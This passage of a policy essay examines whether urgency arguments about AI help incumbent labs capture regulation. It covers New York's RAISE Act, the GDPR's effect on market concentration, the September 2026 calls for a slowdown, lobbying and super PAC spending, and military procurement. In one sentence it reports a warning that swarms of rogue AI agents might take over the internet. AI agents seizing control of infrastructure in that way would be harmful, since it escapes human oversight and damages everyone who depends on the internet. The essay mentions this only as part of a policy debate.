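New York also offers a test of the fourth mechanism. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators hurrying to calm public alarm recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Something like this happened in 2008, when the Treasury had a three-page bank rescue ready. But the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 99 days allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After six months of negotiation with the governor,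 the fines were down to $1 million and $3 million, and much of the text followed California's law. The hurried version was tougher, and the delay gave companies time to lobby. One law can't refute the general claim, but it shows that a slow process can favour incumbents too.

### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI developers hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to build barriers. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when the billion-dollar cost of a training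 run already keeps small firms out.

The first of these reasons no longer applied by the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The second is stronger than ever for companies that train the largest models, but it doesn't apply to someone who adapts another company's published model.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. In nine, they identified withholding or selectively releasing information, and in four they mentioned donations and gifts. Companies can set the agenda without bribing or even persuading anybody, for example by publishing a safety policy that officials then use as the starting point for a law. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured.

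Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) presents a stronger version of this argument, in which public bodies depend on AI companies for infrastructure as well as information. An agency that runs its own work on a lab's models would find it awkward to shut those models down. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can also come from outside the AI industry, since doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition with AI.

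Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. That count is weak evidence of how much capture there is, as they acknowledge. They had collected 25 of the articles because they were about the subject, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they sampled more systematically. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they agreed on no mechanism until they discussed it.

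Birhane and colleagues include playing down risks in their list of mechanisms, but not exaggerating them, so they would have struggled to find the kind of capture that most critics of the labs allege. They end up urging the public to treat capture itself as "an emergency", so even opponents of the industry find the language of urgency useful.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough for economists to measure its effect on competition. The closest well-studied analogy is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. It has applied to companies of all sizes since May 2018.

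The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies, such as advertising networks, more than 27,000 websites used. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

A market split 50%, 30% and 20% among three companies scores 0.38. If the smallest company closes and the other two divide its customers in proportion to their size, the score rises to 0.53.

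In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A team led by Rebecca Janssen studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

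American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR. If some of them then gained on their rivals, a company's opposition to a law doesn't show that the law will hurt its competitive position, because the leader's share can grow even as the whole market shrinks. So although OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 is good evidence of what the company wanted, we can infer little from it about what the bill would have done.

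The GDPR is weak evidence about the effects of haste. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, more than six years before it applied, so its effects on small companies came from regulation rather than from rushing. It also covered a huge number of businesses, whereas the state AI laws cover perhaps a dozen. Their thresholds should prevent most of the direct harm to small companies, but those companies could still lose customers. A hospital might choose a large lab's model because the lab has passed official tests that the law doesn't require its smaller competitor to take.

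### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic rents a lot of computing capacity from Musk's company. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

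The same day, Anthropic's policy chief called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Amodei had described the testing regime in June, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). It would be somewhat like aviation safety. Outside testers would check models above a computing threshold for four kinds of danger, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

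Of the measures proposed that month, the power to block a model is the closest to a licence. Critics have a good precedent for worrying about licences. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) reports that in 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new major carrier. That board had no expiry date, and its power over who could enter the market was much broader than a safety test. A regulator that could block a model only for failing a published test would have less room to protect leading AI companies, although they might still help write the test.

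The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had been calling Amodei's strategy regulatory capture since before the September essay. On the right, Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created. On the left, Noah (2026) supported regulation in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Wei and colleagues had already noted that some people who allege capture have their own interests, and this applies to investors in companies trying to catch up.

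The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the usual model of capture is wrong here. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026), he argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk are all sincere, and that each believes the world will be best off if his own company wins the race. He thinks they worry about safety, but worry even more about someone else getting there first. His evidence is that their spending on computing power was still growing while they talked about a pause.

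That evidence is weaker than Cowen suggests. A lab that wanted a shared slowdown but doubted the others would comply would also keep buying chips. OpenAI had restricted work on its Astra model in August, which was costly and is some evidence of sincerity. Even if Cowen is right about the motive, people who have it are poorly qualified to decide on everyone's behalf, because someone who honestly believes his own company must win will find it hard to judge fairly whether a competitor's model is too dangerous to release.

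The effect of a slowdown depends more on its design than on the motives of the people who ask for it. Suppose the leading labs are six months ahead of everyone else:

- If only the leaders stop, for four months, their lead shrinks to two months.
- If everyone stops for four months, the lead is still six months, and the leaders keep earning money from the best products.
- If a rule caps how capable any model may be, the followers reach the cap six months after the leaders, and the lead disappears.
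- If only licensed companies may train large models, the lead of those that get a licence grows for as long as the others are kept waiting.

Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) say that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. This is true of the second and fourth designs but not the first and third. A ban on selling chips to China would also protect American labs from some of their competitors, whether or not it improved safety.

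Labs that privately agree to hold back their products would also normally risk breaking antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel would form at all, because Zuckerberg does not want to join one and technology executives are so competitive. An agreement without Meta would be the first design in the list, under which the leaders lose their lead, so they would have little reason to stick to it.

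No binding slowdown followed, so nobody can observe who gains from one. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump resisted the idea and lashed out at Anthropic. If Amodei's warnings were meant to win the government's favour, they had not worked by then.

### Federal override and the race with China

AI companies also use urgency to argue against regulation. Wei and colleagues found that the companies regularly told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. Birhane and colleagues found that "national interest" was among the most common justifications in the news.

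The companies that make this argument stand to gain from it at least as directly as Anthropic would from a testing law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't. Copyright owners were suing OpenAI at the time. The danger it described may be real, but the measures it requested would also have saved it a great deal of money.

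In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would slow America down. Amodei opposed the moratorium, arguing that AI was advancing too fast to rule out state action for a decade, so both sides argued from urgency. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill failed in the autumn. Trump signed his order in December. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding.

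Before the president acted, Congress had considered overriding the states twice within a year and declined both times. Step 2 of the urgency argument, that the ordinary process is too slow, therefore doesn't describe what happened.

Overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act would mainly relieve the incumbents, because both laws already exempt small companies from their main duties. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws often argue that it would help small companies that can't afford to follow fifty sets of rules. That is a fair argument about broader state laws, such as those on automated hiring. A federal law could still be an improvement on SB 53 and the RAISE Act if it replaced them with something at least as strict, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for in September.

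### What the money bought

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The older technology companies spend the most. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both company records.

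Lobbying records show which subjects a company discussed but not what it asked for, so a company that wanted strict safety standards could file the same entry as one that wanted none. Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Election spending is easier to interpret. Super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, opposed state AI rules. Public First supported regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated group. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super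 PAC* (2026). The $21.3 million is nearly four times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost in June.

The general election went worse for the industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, which together spent $250 million, won all their safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

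The share of a super PAC's candidates who win is a bad measure of its influence, because the PAC can raise that share by backing candidates who are certain to win. A loss doesn't prove that the money was wasted, either. Stan wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (July 2026) that one aim of the spending was to punish lawmakers who push state rules. If a few legislators saw what happened to Bores and decided not to write a bill, the spending worked, though no election result would show it.

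This record counts against the simplest version of the entrenchment claim, that incumbents as a group stir up fear to get themselves regulated. The largest known industry network spent its money trying to prevent regulation. Anthropic, the main exception, funded a cause that most voters already supported.

### Lower standards in the name of the race

Incumbents can also gain when a government buys their products without the usual checks. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that claims about an arms race and existential risk are weakening safety standards for military AI and taking decisions about risk away from democratic institutions.

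Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risks, and that letting technical experts decide how much risk to accept is a sign of an autocratic society. He held this view during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a race with China is no excuse for abandoning it. They say that AI labs and safety organisations now both measure the risks and decide how much to accept, and that these groups use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than engineers do, so a system can sound as thoroughly tested as a reactor when it isn't.

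Khlaaf and Myers West also doubt that AI performs well enough to justify the military's enthusiasm. That objection goes out of date quickly as models improve, but the argument about who should set the standard doesn't depend on it, because a very capable system can still fail in ways that nobody has checked for.

Critics of urgency arguments are less convincing when they treat existential risk and the arms race as one excuse. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. A 1% chance that AI kills everybody in the next year amounts to 10,000 expected deaths per million, a hundred times Starr's limit. By Starr's method, anyone who believes in that risk has a reason to want much stricter standards. The belief supports weaker standards only if a rival will build the system anyway and arriving second would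 be worse.

The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models is a practical example of that addition. Engineers who certify a weapon or an aircraft want to know how often it fails and under what conditions, and a month leaves little time to find this out about a model. The companies that sell the models get a large customer sooner, while soldiers and civilians bear most of the risk of failure. The deadline results from urgency itself, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to set one so short without the race.
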